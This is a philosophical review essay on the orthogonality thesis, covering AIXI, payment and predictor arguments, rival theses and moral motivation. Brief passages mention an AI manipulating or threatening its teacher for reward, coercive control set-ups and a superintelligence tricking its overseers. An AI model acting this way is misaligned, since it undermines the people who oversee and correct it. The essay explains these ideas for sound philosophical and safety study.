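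The weaker wording is also ambiguous. Cooper thinks Armstrong meant that few pairings of high intelligence and motivation are impossible, but finds it more natural to read him as saying that a highly intelligent agent is almost equally likely to have any motivation. The second reading makes the thesis an evidential claim rather than a claim about possibility. Armstrong's words "could have" favour the first reading, as do his arguments, which are about what people could build rather than what they probably will build. His abstract makes this less clear by describing Bostrom's thesis as the idea that goals and intelligence levels "are independent of each other".

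These versions also use "intelligence" in a broad sense. Armstrong's superhuman AI is better than the best human at all or almost all tasks, including writing novels and motivating employees. If a goal left an AI superb at planning but bad at motivating people, that goal would be an exception to Armstrong's claim about superhuman AI but not to Bostrom's thesis.

Another revision narrowed the range of goals that Armstrong's theoretical evidence covers. In the draft, he treated every goal as equivalent to maximizing a utility function and relied on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that no computer could run. A commenter objected that AIXI can maximize only a reward signal received through its senses, not a utility function over the outside world. Armstrong therefore limited the published claim to any "measurable" goal that someone could pair with a reward signal. The thesis itself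 has no such limit, so this evidence supports only part of it.

The Bayesian version, which is relative to what people know before they start building superintelligent AI, appears only in the draft. Armstrong predicted there that the orthogonality thesis would have "pretty much collapsed" by the eve of the first AIs, because people would know which goals those AIs were likely to have. In the same sentence he said that an AI with any goal could still be constructed in theory. He therefore expected people's uncertainty about the likely outcome to mostly disappear and the possibility claim to survive. The published paper replaces this discussion with a short passage about AI designers. In it, Armstrong says that a specific team using specific methods will aim at a narrow range of goals, and that the thesis is relevant to them mainly as a warning that high intelligence won't guarantee good ones.

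### Yudkowsky's weak and strong forms

The Alignment Forum article that Yudkowsky edited with others divides the thesis into a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is that for every tractable goal, there is a possible agent that pursues it. A goal is tractable, roughly, if working out how to achieve it is not hopelessly hard. Making paperclips is tractable, but making the number of apples on a table both even and odd is not, because the goal contradicts itself. Armstrong would allow an agent to have such a goal, but Yudkowsky's thesis is about agents that can optimize for their goals, and no agent could optimize for this one.

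The weak form is true of a goal if at least one possible agent could pursue it. The article gives the example of AIXI-tl, a computationally limited variant of AIXI whose goals can only be direct functions of its sensory data. It would be hard to adapt AIXI-tl to create huge diamonds in the outside world, but the weak form still holds for that goal if some other architecture could pursue it.

Strong orthogonality is the further claim that such an agent need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient, because pursuing the goal involves no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve it. If this is true, a superintelligence that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at making them as one that makes them because aliens pay it to. Strong orthogonality would be false if the first superintelligence needed a blind spot to stop it from noticing that paperclips are pointless,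 and the blind spot also made it worse at planning. The weak form would still be true in that case, because the superintelligence would still be maximizing paperclips.

Yudkowsky intends his thesis to be true in practice and not just by definition, so a defender cannot make difficulties of this kind part of the goal's definition. He would count it as evidence against the thesis if an agent had special trouble making sure that it kept wanting paperclips, or designing a successor that wanted them, while an agent that cared about all sapient life had no such trouble. However, he excludes goals that specify how an agent must think as well as what it must bring about. For example, an agent that wants to prove theorems without ever imagining a diagram falls outside his thesis, though probably not outside Armstrong's.

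Like Bostrom, Yudkowsky describes the orthogonality thesis as a claim about the logical space of possible agents. Strong orthogonality adds a comparison of how well those agents would work, but it doesn't imply that all goals are equally likely. Paperclip maximizers could be as easy to run as any other agent and still be very rare because almost nobody wants one.

### Another meaning of "strong" and "weak"

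Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, use "strong" and "weak" for a different distinction. They ask whether a level of intelligence and a goal are compatible in every environment (strong) or only in some (weak). "Every-environment thesis" and "some-environment thesis" would be less confusing names.

Strong orthogonality and the every-environment thesis can each be true without the other. Paperclip maximizers might work as well as any other agent but, when among powerful rivals, switch to a goal that would win the rivals' trust. Strong orthogonality could then be true and the every-environment thesis false. Or they might keep their goal in every environment but need ten times as much computing power as a benevolent agent to plan equally well. The every-environment thesis could then be true and strong orthogonality false.

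The every-environment thesis is so demanding that cases with no special connection to intelligence can refute it. Suppose a mind-reading tyrant destroys every agent that doesn't have the final goal of serving him. Few pairings of intelligence and final goal would last long in his territory, but he would destroy clever and stupid agents alike. The cases Miller and colleagues discuss are more informative, because in most of them an AI's decision to change its goal depends on how intelligent it is.

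Their published version is also clearer about its target than the preprint, whose title refers to a violation of "the Orthogonality Thesis". The published title adds the word "Strong".

Armstrong once calls his own restricted thesis "strong", which adds to the confusion. He means only that it is stronger than the claim about extremely little constraint.

### The rival theses

Armstrong's two counter-theses concern superintelligences that humans design, and he revised both before publication. Incompleteness began as the claim that there are "some goals" that no such superintelligence could have, which Armstrong changed to "large categories of goals" in the published paper. A single unreachable goal would make the draft version true, but not the published one. The change fits the new wording of his own thesis, since one unreachable goal would be very little constraint. It also means that the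 full possibility claim for such AIs and the published version of incompleteness could both be false, as they would be if humans could give a superintelligence every goal but one.

If intelligent systems cannot have certain goals, those goals need not be bad ones. The Alignment Forum article reports, with some doubt about the exact quotation, that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave significant probability to the related idea that only some tractable goals can be stable in powerful AI systems that reflect on themselves, and that human-friendly goals may not be among them. Such a limit would be bad news for anyone who hoped that intelligence would rule out dangerous goals.

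Convergence is a necessity claim, but only about what humans can design. In the published paper, Armstrong adds that the "small set" of goals it allows is smaller than the space of current human motivations. His examples of human motivation range from religious saints to serial killers and "instinctive accountants", so a set of ten thousand goals could still count as small.

People who believe in convergence often have a particular morality in mind. Armstrong cites András Kornai, who makes a necessity claim about all agents, starting from the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that they must respect one another's rights to freedom and well-being. Armstrong also cites Mark Waser, who claims only that AIs will tend towards certain moralities if they begin with some mild constraints.

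Universalist moral internalism is the view that knowing what is right necessarily motivates every agent that knows it. The name comes from the Alignment Forum article, whose editors had not heard of a standard term. They say that orthogonality flatly contradicts the view. Bostrom disagrees, saying that his thesis could be true even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully comprehends them, because an agent might be excellent at means-ends reasoning but lack whatever faculty it needs to comprehend those facts. Universalist moral internalism supports a necessity claim about intelligent agents only with the added premise that enough intelligence always brings moral knowledge.

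The diagonality thesis, Jessica Taylor's formulation of a view suggested by the philosopher Nick Land, is that final goals tend to converge to a point as intelligence increases. Unlike Armstrong's convergence claim, it isn't restricted to AIs that humans design, and it allows exceptions because it describes a tendency. Either claim could be true without the other. Convergence would be true and diagonality false if human-designed superintelligences always had one of five goals, and further increases in intelligence never narrowed these down. The reverse would hold if nearly all agents approached a single goal but humans could deliberately build a superintelligence with any other.

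Taylor holds the obliqueness thesis, which says that diagonality and strong orthogonality are both false, because she thinks agents do not divide neatly into beliefs that converge and values that stay fixed. As an agent becomes more intelligent, some of its values would change along with its beliefs, but different agents need not end up valuing the same things. Denying both theses would be a fairly modest claim on its own. If paperclip maximizers needed 1% more computing power than other agents, and goals did not converge, both theses would be false even if every agent's values were completely separate from its beliefs. Obliqueness is distinctive because it also makes a claim about how agents are put together. It doesn't rule out any particular goal, so someone who accepts it can also accept that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible.

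### Which theses conflict

In the table, "orthogonality thesis" means Bostrom's version, and "little constraint" means Armstrong's published claim about superhuman AIs that humans could build. The table uses the published wording of incompleteness.

| Theses | Can both be true? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality thesis and incompleteness | Yes | Many agents might be logically possible but beyond what humans could build |
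| Orthogonality thesis and convergence | Yes | Humans might be able to build only a few of the possible kinds of superintelligence |
| Little constraint and incompleteness | Not if humans can build superintelligence | Ruling out large categories of goals is more than an extremely small constraint |
| Little constraint and convergence | Not if humans can build superintelligence | Having to choose from a small set of goals is a severe constraint |
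| Bayesian version and incompleteness | Yes | Some goals might be unreachable although nobody knows it yet |
| Convergence and incompleteness | Yes | Convergence implies incompleteness, because large categories of goals lie outside the small set |
| Orthogonality thesis and universalist moral internalism | Yes | A highly intelligent agent might lack moral knowledge |
| Orthogonality thesis and diagonality | Yes | A tendency towards one goal allows for agents with other goals |
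| Orthogonality thesis and obliqueness | Yes | An agent can be possible even if its goal makes it harder to build or run |
| Strong orthogonality and convergence | Yes | Agents might work equally well with any goal, while human methods could instil only a few |
| Strong orthogonality and diagonality | It depends on the cause | They conflict if greater intelligence itself undermines other goals, but not if goals converge because builders choose the same one |
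| Strong orthogonality and obliqueness | No | Obliqueness includes the denial of strong orthogonality |
| Diagonality and obliqueness | No | Obliqueness includes the denial of diagonality |
| Strong orthogonality and the every-environment thesis | Yes | One concerns how hard a goal is to pursue, and the other concerns where an agent can keep it |

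## Can any goal be combined with high intelligence in principle?

Bostrom and Yudkowsky make claims about which agents are logically possible, so even an agent that nobody could build can support those claims. Armstrong begins with one such agent, AIXI, and then moves to agents that could exist in our universe.

### AIXI and replaceable utility functions

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised AIXI as an ideal learner that could cope with any environment a computer program can describe. It starts with almost no knowledge of the world. In each cycle it takes an action, then receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a number. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives a one-line rule for its action in cycle k of a life of m cycles. With T for the universal computer that he calls U, the rule is:

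aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ_{q: T(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The rule is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that might describe the environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The last sum covers every program that, when T runs it with AIXI's actions a as input, would output exactly the observations o and rewards r under consideration. This excludes programs that conflict with what AIXI has already seen. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so AIXI favours simple explanations. The square brackets contain the total reward from now on. The alternating sums and maxima average over what the environment might do and choose the best action at each step, and "arg max" selects the action with the highest resulting value.

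Suppose AIXI has one cycle left, and only two programs fit everything it has seen, one 10 bits long and the other 12 bits long. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so AIXI in effect gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Under the shorter program, the left button yields a reward of 1 and the right button yields nothing. Under the longer program, the left button yields nothing and the right button yields 10. The expected reward is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the left button and 0.2 × 10 = 2 for the right, so AIXI presses the right button.

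If we replace the total reward in the square brackets with the number of green lights AIXI sees, and only the left button turns on a green light under both programs, AIXI will press the left button. Its programs, their weights and its way of searching are the same as before. Armstrong relied on this ability to change the goal separately when he claimed in his draft that AIXI and its computable variants work for any utility function.

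That claim needs correcting because Hutter's AIXI maximises a signal that reaches it through its senses. The same correction led Armstrong to limit his published argument to measurable goals. If AIXI's reward is the number of paperclips a camera counts, a photograph of a million paperclips placed in front of the lens earns as much reward as a million real ones. Hutter wrote that a robot with an AIXI brain might also manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward.

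Later work widened the range of goals. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) assigns utilities to whole histories of actions and observations, with AIXI's reward as a special case. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) proves that an AIXI-like agent has an optimal policy for any continuous utility function over histories. Continuity roughly means that events far enough in the future barely affect utility.

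They also give an example of what can go wrong without continuity. An agent receives 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at time t, and nothing if it never presses. Pressing at time 2 yields 0.5 and pressing at time 100 yields 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better and no policy is best. This is a mild exception, because an agent that waits until time 1,000 still gets 0.999. It also disappears if the agent has a finite life and finitely many options, since one of its policies must then be at least as good as all the others.

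A utility function over histories can come closer to a goal about the outside world than a reward signal can. A designer could define the score as the number of paperclips one should expect given AIXI's whole history. Because that history includes AIXI's own actions, putting a photograph of paperclips in front of its camera would not raise the score. However, the function must give the same score to any two worlds that produce the same history. If two such worlds are equally probable, and one contains no paperclips while the other contains 1,000 in a sealed box that AIXI never opens, both score 500. The designer would also need a way to identify paperclips inside every program that AIXI considers, which is much harder to provide than a reward signal.

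An agent with the right goal might still not be highly intelligent. Armstrong calls AIXI the theoretically best reward maximiser, and Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, claimed to have strong arguments that it is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that whether this is true depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, T. That choice determines which programs are short, and so what AIXI expects before it has seen anything.

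Leike and Hutter constructed a "dogmatic" AIXI that gives great weight to an environment where departing from some fixed routine means zero reward forever. In one version, as long as the routine's expected value is above 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the expected value of departing from it is at most 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. AIXI therefore keeps to the routine, however silly it is, and never gets evidence that departing would not have ended its reward.

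These results don't refute Armstrong, because he needs only one highly intelligent agent for each goal and can choose any T, including a different one for each goal. A starting assumption that makes an agent bad at producing paperclips might not hinder one that counts sand. But he can't assume that plugging a goal into AIXI produces a highly intelligent agent.

No computer could run AIXI. A program could produce a series of guesses that eventually settled on AIXI's next action, but there is no general way to tell when it has settled. The intelligence measure on which AIXI scores highest is not computable either (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026). In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2000) constructed a computable substitute that outperforms any other agent limited to time t and space l, but its computing time is on the order of t × 2^l. If l is 1,000 bits, enough for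 about 125 letters of text, that is roughly 10^301 times t.

Much cruder approximations of AIXI do run. Hutter's 2012 article reports that one of them learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. The same algorithm pursued a different reward in each game, so a real system can have replaceable goals, though this one was not very intelligent. AIXI itself supports only a claim about logical coherence.

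### A designer with unlimited resources

Armstrong next considers physically realisable agents. He imagines an AIXI-like super-agent with goal G and the task of designing an AI that could exist in our world and would achieve G there. The super-agent would use its vast intelligence to find the most effective design possible. Although it could not exist in practice, if it can succeed in the thought experiment, then a highly intelligent agent with goal G could exist.

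This argument depends on whether the designer can succeed. With unlimited resources, the designer could find a suitable agent if one is possible, but it couldn't create one that logic or physics rules out. A mathematician with unlimited time still couldn't find an even prime greater than 2. Someone who thinks G can't be combined with high intelligence in our universe will expect the designer to fail.

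The designer might also succeed without building an intelligent agent whose final goal is G, because it only wants an AI that achieves G. If the most effective design were a huge but stupid machine, or a clever agent that wanted praise and received it for achieving G, the designer would choose that. Armstrong could tell the designer to consider only highly intelligent agents that want G for its own sake, but the argument was supposed to establish that such agents are possible.

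Armstrong also uses the thought experiment to show how much his opponents must deny. If no efficient real-world agent could have goal G, a highly motivated human society would fail to design one even with a million years to try, no pattern of reinforcement learning could train one, and no environment could make one evolve. To explain why a society would want to build an agent with a terrible goal, Armstrong imagines a truthful and powerful being that promises great rewards for the design, threatens destruction if people fail, and guarantees that nobody will ever use the design.

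These consequences do follow, but Armstrong acknowledges that they all derive from the claim that no such agent can exist. They are therefore not separate reasons to doubt that claim, and anyone with a proof that G was impossible would accept them all. In the draft, he concluded that people can assume the thesis in the theoretical case until someone names such a G and argues strongly that it meets all these conditions. This presumption is sensible for an ordinary goal such as making paperclips, for which nobody has identified an obstacle, but it doesn't prove anything about goals in general.

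One item on Armstrong's list is easier to compare with experience. He says his opponents must also believe that a human society, treated as a single agent, could not achieve G even if it had ample resources and was strongly motivated to do so. People have organised themselves to dig canals, fight wars and land on the moon, and many of them worked for wages and did not care about the result.

### Planning for pay

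Yudkowsky's payment argument uses this ability to pursue almost anything as a means. To earn the aliens' money, people would have to answer the factual questions of how many paperclips a policy would produce and how to find a policy that produces a lot of them. According to the Alignment Forum article, they would also harvest food, because starving workers make fewer paperclips.

An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake needs answers to the same questions as someone paid to make them. Yudkowsky concludes that if someone could work out how to achieve a goal when paid, an agent could exist that has that goal and is at least as good at achieving it.

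This argument has an advantage over the unlimited-designer argument because ordinary human brains can do the planning it requires, so it supports a claim about physically realisable agents of roughly human intelligence. To extend it to superintelligence, we have to assume that a superintelligence could plan for things it valued only as means. That is hard to deny, since an agent that could plan only for what it valued in itself would be a poor planner.

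The example of a paid planner doesn't yet show that an agent could plan as well without payment. A paid engineer also has other human motives, including the curiosity that may have led her to study metallurgy. Perhaps a mind that cared only about paperclips would never learn enough to plan well. The Alignment Forum article argues, however, that an agent doesn't need to value science for its own sake if it understands, at least as well as humans do, why an investigation will be useful later.

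That reply works for an agent that already has the understanding. It doesn't explain how the agent acquired it, but the possibility claim doesn't require that explanation. An agent might learn metallurgy while it is curious and later come to want only paperclips. The objection in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, that evolved intelligence is inherently value-laden, also concerns how intelligence arises rather than which agents are possible.

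The argument doesn't cover a few goals because payment would interfere with them. For example, someone hired to ensure that nobody ever receives payment for anything would fail by being paid. The article also mentions the odd goal of making paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips. The argument from payment is not evidence for or against the possibility of such goals.

### A predictor joined to a goal

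Someone who knows which plan would make the most paperclips has nearly everything needed to build an agent that carries it out. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* quotes Yudkowsky's 2013 argument that if we can answer the factual question of how many paperclips each action leads to, we can build a paperclip-seeking agent by "hooking up that answer to motor output".

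Such an agent could have a predictor that forecasts the results of each plan, a scorer that ranks those results and a mechanism that carries out the top-ranked plan. Suppose the predictor forecasts that plan A will produce 9,000 paperclips and 10 hospital beds, and plan B will produce 200 paperclips and 4,000 hospital beds. The agent will carry out A if its scorer counts paperclips and B if it counts hospital beds. Replacing the scorer therefore changes the agent's goal without changing the predictor.

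Armstrong considers two predictors. One is a supercomputer outside the universe that knows the laws of physics, calculates the future and advises an obedient agent inside the universe. This example supports at most a claim about logical coherence. The other is an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers human questions about the world. Armstrong argues that if people could build an Oracle, they could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G. That AI would ask the Oracle what each possible decision would lead to and choose the one that best served G.

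Armstrong also makes this argument in reverse. If the orthogonality thesis is false, he says, Oracles must be impossible. But any superintelligence has to predict the consequences of its actions to choose between them. It would be strange if an agent could do this with one goal but automatically lost the ability when its goal changed.

But a predictor can only evaluate plans that something else proposes. A plan with 50 yes-or-no decisions has 2^50 versions, or about 1.1 × 10^15, and an Oracle that assessed a million of them per second would need about 36 years to assess them all. A human-level AI might ask about a few thousand and never think of the best one. The combined system would then predict outcomes at a superhuman level but still be no better than a human at coming up with plans. To plan at a superhuman level, it would also need the Oracle to suggest plans for any goal the user named.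 A critic who thinks that planning skill can't be separated from an agent's own values will deny that such an Oracle is possible.

The scorer must also recognise the goal in the predictor's answers. This is easy for paperclips, but a scorer that could reliably distinguish just from unjust societies would itself need a great deal of understanding. Armstrong deliberately leaves aside how to measure a goal. The Oracle must also be honest with every user. If it has its own aims and slants its answers to promote them, the combined system may pursue those aims instead of G.

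The argument works for any goal that a scorer can recognise, provided that a general planner can exist and will serve any user. If humans could build that planner, they could also build the combined system, so this argument may support a stronger conclusion than the others. But an opponent of the orthogonality thesis may not accept the assumption about the planner, and Armstrong supports it mainly by arguing that the alternative is counterintuitive.

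### The number of possible minds

Yudkowsky's argument from the number of possible minds makes no assumptions about planners. If a million bits can specify a mind, a claim that some mind has a given property has 2^1,000,000 chances to be true. The Alignment Forum article uses the argument to support such claims and to attack claims about all minds.

However, having many chances helps only if at least one can succeed. Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, so none of the 2^1,000,000 programs of a million bits can do it. Even if a property is possible, a large number of minds doesn't guarantee that one of them has it. If each mind has a 1 in 2^2,000,000 chance of having the property, the expected number with it among 2^1,000,000 minds is 2^(−1,000,000), effectively zero. The argument from the number of minds applies to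 any property, so it would also suggest that there is a brilliant planner who can't tell good plans from bad ones, which is a contradiction.

The number of possible minds is a good reason to be suspicious of confident claims about what every AI will want. For example, people sometimes ask why an AI would make paperclips when it wouldn't have any fun doing it, forgetting that a mind need not pursue fun at all. But the number of possible minds doesn't establish that any particular combination of goal and intelligence is possible.

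### Exceptions at a fixed level of intelligence

Even if all these arguments work for the goal of making paperclips, some other goals may be exceptions. Whether they are exceptions often depends on whether the agent only has to have the goal or also has to be good at achieving it.

A contradictory goal, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, is impossible to achieve. If an agent is certain of this, every action has the same expected utility, so the goal gives it no reason to choose any particular action. An agent that is not yet certain can still look for a way to achieve the goal. Yudkowsky's version of the thesis therefore does not cover this goal, but Armstrong's does.

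Other goals are consistent but hopelessly difficult to achieve. In Yudkowsky's example, an agent wants the SHA-512 hash of a digitized description of the universe's quantum state to be 0 as often as possible. SHA-512 is a standard procedure that turns any data into a string of 512 bits, and small changes in the data scramble the result. If the results are effectively random, each state has about a 1 in 10^154 chance of giving 0. People couldn't work out how to achieve this goal even if aliens paid them, so the payment argument gives no reason to think that a competent hash maximizer is possible. But an agent with this goal might still be superb at prediction and planning generally, which is all that intelligence in Bostrom's sense requires.

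Goals about an agent's own intelligence are exceptions to the claim that any goal can be combined with high intelligence, but mainly if the combination has to last. Armstrong says that an agent that wants above all to be less efficient could start at any level of intelligence, although it is hard to see how it would have become highly intelligent.

Armstrong's most complicated example is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement for a more intelligent version of itself. Kurt Gödel showed that for any consistent set of axioms and rules strong enough for basic arithmetic, there is a true statement they cannot prove. Suppose the agent at level n can prove exactly what a system Sₙ can prove, and each system can prove everything the previous one can.

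At level n, the agent wants to prove the Gödel statement of Sₙ₊₁. Sₙ₊₁ can't prove that statement, so the weaker Sₙ can't either. If the agent rises to level n + 1, its goal refers to the Gödel statement of Sₙ₊₂, which it can't prove either. No increase in intelligence will help it succeed. It can still have the goal at every level, just as it can have the goal of disproving modus ponens.

Goals that are too complex to store are clearer exceptions, because an agent can't have them at all. Armstrong also excludes goals that an agent would need twenty years to check each time. The storage limit follows from counting. Each bit doubles the number of states a memory can have, so a 20-bit memory has 2^20 = 1,048,576 states and can distinguish at most that many goals. If there are two million goals, at least 951,424 of them have no state of their own.

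A second agent might use its 20 bits to represent different goals, so this doesn't yet show that any goal is impossible for every agent with that much memory. Showing that requires counting whole agents. If 20 bits specify everything about an agent, including how it interprets its memory, there are at most 1,048,576 such agents and, if each has one final goal, at most that many final goals among them.

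Any goal with a finite description fits in some finite memory, but no finite memory is large enough to hold every such goal. If an agent can use only a limited amount of matter, some goals have descriptions too long for any physically realisable agent to store, even though a larger agent with those goals would be logically coherent.

### Do the exceptions defeat the thesis?

In *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?*, Lincoln Cannon argues that exceptions like these weaken the thesis more than Bostrom admits. He distinguishes limits that come from an agent's anatomy, such as limited memory, from limits that come from its environment, such as logic and physics. The environmental limits rule out innumerable goals, because pursuing them would undermine them. Bostrom says such qualifications must not obscure his basic point, but Cannon replies that, strictly speaking, they defeat it.

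Cannon is right that the excluded regions are large. Suppose a goal divides 30 possible outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable ones. There are 2^30, or 1,073,741,824, such goals. Agents that can be fully specified in 20 bits could have at most 1,048,576 of them, or about 0.1%. With 100 outcomes, the share would fall to 1 in 2^80. If "more or less any final goal" means nearly all goals by number, the thesis is false for these agents and for any others whose size in bits is small compared with the number of outcomes.

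However, most of the excluded goals are arbitrary lists of outcomes that have no shorter description. Nobody in the debate claims that an agent will want to bring about outcomes 3, 7, 8 and 19 but not the others. The goals people argue about, such as making paperclips, counting sand or relieving suffering, appear to have much shorter descriptions. Memory limits exclude goals because their descriptions are too long, not because the goals are evil or pointless. An agent might have enough memory for "make paperclips" but not for a complete description of human morality.

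Extra memory also reduces the problem, and more capable agents usually have more of it. Cannon's anatomical limit therefore restricts simple agents most, while the dispute is mainly about highly intelligent ones. His environmental limit mostly concerns whether an agent can keep a goal over time, which is a separate question from whether it can have the goal.

Cannon's objection works against a literal reading of Bostrom's phrase, but not against a version of the thesis that states its exclusions. Given the objection, defenders of the thesis should stop talking as if the exceptions were rare. They can say instead that high intelligence is compatible with any goal an agent can store and check, as long as the goal isn't about the agent's own intelligence and isn't hopelessly hard to plan for.

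### From possible agents to buildable ones

This restricted thesis is well supported as a claim about logical coherence. AIXI shows how one planning procedure can serve many goals, though a badly chosen T can ruin its performance. The case for physically realisable agents depends more on the payment and predictor arguments. Both assume that an agent could use a general planning ability for an end unrelated to the values that helped to develop it. This is plausible, because many people do something similar at work, but it has not been proved. Universalist moral internalists would reject the assumption for immoral goals if they think great intelligence always brings moral knowledge.

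Arguments that assume unlimited computing power show little about what people could build, because they ignore the resources needed to find and run an agent. Suppose a safe opens with one particular 256-bit key. The key exists, and someone with unlimited computing power could find it by trying every combination, but a computer that tried a billion billion keys per second would need about 4 × 10^51 years to try them all. Similarly, a highly intelligent agent with goal G might exist among the possible designs even though no human method would ever find it. Assuming unlimited resources also hides any differences in how much computing power different goals require, because an agent that needs a trillion times more than another counts as equally possible.

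The Alignment Forum article responds by questioning why agents should be computationally feasible for only some goals. By early 2017, researchers had specified agents that could reason about their own successors and have any utility function, but the agents' computing time grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the propositions they considered. For scale, 2^(2^n) is already about 10^308 when n is 10. The article argues that an opponent must believe researchers can make these algorithms efficient for protecting all sapient life, but never for making paperclips. Nobody has given a good reason to expect such a difference, but that is weaker evidence that any goal can be pursued efficiently than a working method would be.

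Armstrong argues that if people can build human-level AI, they could probably give it any goal that some human has had, most directly by copying that person's brain. Human goals vary so much that this already covers a wide range.

To go beyond human goals, he proposes a single AI with two parts, related like a gunman and a hostage. A simple component would measure progress towards G and punish or erase the other part if progress stopped. The other part would be a human-level AI that wanted above all to survive. The whole system would work towards G even though its most intelligent part valued G only as a means. Whether the system has G as its final goal therefore depends on whether the agent is the whole system or only the part that plans.

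Methods of this kind become less reliable as the AI becomes more intelligent. Armstrong suggests that a committee of human-level AIs dedicated to G could supervise a superintelligence, but concedes that this would fail if the superintelligence could trick or seduce any group of human-level minds. He also imagines promising a moral AI something very good tomorrow if it pursues G today, then switching it off at the end of the day and starting again with a new copy. This works only if every copy believes the promise, and a superintelligence might well guess what had happened to the previous copies.

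## Does high intelligence require moral motivation?

The arguments that high intelligence can be combined with any goal assume that an agent could understand morality and still not act on it. Many people doubt this. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett describe an unspoken assumption that AI systems will become more moral as they become more intelligent. To show that every highly intelligent agent must be moral, people would need a longer argument than they usually give.

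### The argument in four premises

1. There are moral truths, and they apply to every agent.
2. Any agent above some level of intelligence would know whatever moral truths there are.
3. Any agent that knows a moral truth has some motivation to act on it.
4. That motivation always outweighs the agent's other motives.

If all four premises are true, every agent above that level does what morality demands. This conclusion requires each premise to hold for every possible agent. If one holds only usually, the argument shows at most that highly intelligent agents are usually moral.

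The conclusion doesn't follow without all four premises. If moral claims are systematically false, as error theorists hold, there is no moral truth to know, so the other three premises could be true and have no consequences. If intelligence doesn't guarantee moral knowledge, an agent could be able to design spacecraft without knowing that cruelty is wrong. If moral knowledge doesn't guarantee motivation, the agent could know that cruelty is wrong and not care. And if other motives can outweigh moral ones, it might feel some reluctance to hurt people but do it anyway because its desire for paperclips is stronger.

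A moral realist, who believes there are objective moral truths, can accept the orthogonality thesis, because the existence of those truths does not guarantee that an intelligent agent will learn them or act on them. In Haggstrom's example, an AI whose only goal is to win at Go could work out that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments, or would reduce the world's balance of pleasure over suffering, without changing its behaviour. He uses the name "Moral Realism Tall Order" for the three assumptions that together would change it. They are moral realism, the claim that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn the true morality, and a form of moral internalism on which knowing the true morality compels the agent to act on it.

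His version of internalism combines the third and fourth premises, which are better treated separately. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines internalism as a necessary link between a sincere moral judgement and "at least a minimal motivation" to act on it. A strong desire for paperclips could easily outweigh a minimal motivation.

*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, the AI will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to. This argument depends on the phrase "genuine moral agent" covering the other three premises. The paper also says that moral rules are not physical laws and that free agents deserve blame when they break moral rules, which suggests that an agent can know a moral rule and still break it. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) is more cautious. It says that the idea that AIs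 will become moral by themselves rests on many assumptions, including that AIs which know about morality will base their decisions on it and not on other considerations.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (*Analysis*, 2024), Dung cites a large 2020 survey of philosophers in which about 65% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower. Even those who hold both views may reject the second or fourth premise.

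An agent that satisfied all four premises might still be dangerous to humans. Haggstrom cites Bostrom's example of a world in which hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter, is true. A superintelligence that obeyed it would have strong reasons to turn all available matter, including people, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

### Can a belief motivate by itself?

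The best-known objection to the third premise comes from Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he attacked the popular idea that people are virtuous only as far as they make their passions obey their reason. In a later work, he wrote that reason, in the strict sense of judging truth and falsehood, "can never, of itself, be any motive to the will". He thought that what people ordinarily call reason is often a calm passion that takes a long view. On this view, someone who gets up early to exercise is acting on a calm desire for health, despite a desire for sleep that feels stronger.

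Hume didn't deny that learning facts can change what people want. A reader's comment on an Oxford University Press article (2015) gives the example of someone who wants gin and finds out that their glass contains petrol. They stop wanting to drink what is in the glass, but only because they never wanted petrol, and they still want gin.

The modern Humean theory holds that motivation takes both a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (Smith, 1987) gave an influential defence of this theory, based on the idea that beliefs and desires have different "directions of fit". A belief should change to fit the world, just as a thermometer's reading should match the temperature of the room. A desire leads the agent to change the world, much as a thermostat turns on the heating when the room is colder than its setting. Smith argues that having a goal means being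 in a state of the second kind, so nobody can be motivated without a desire.

An opponent can accept this and still say that a belief produced the desire. On the Kantian view, as *A Defence of a Humean View of Motivation* describes it, some motivations, including moral and prudential ones, originate in beliefs alone. Suppose someone believes that a tooth will hurt next month and wants to see a dentist. Both sides agree that the person has this desire, but a Kantian can say that the belief about future pain was enough to create it, while a Humean will say that the person already wanted to avoid future pain. *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a reply in the same journal, praised Smith's paper for clarifying the debate but argued that he had neither identified the central issue nor settled it in the Humeans' favour.

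Even a proof of the Humean theory would not establish the orthogonality thesis. According to the theory, an agent can't act without a desire, but the theory doesn't specify which desires an agent can have. If every possible intelligent agent wanted to do what is right, all of them could have moral motives without any belief motivating them by itself. As Bostrom uses it, the theory rules out one argument for a necessity claim, in which intelligence leads to moral beliefs and those beliefs alone produce moral motives.

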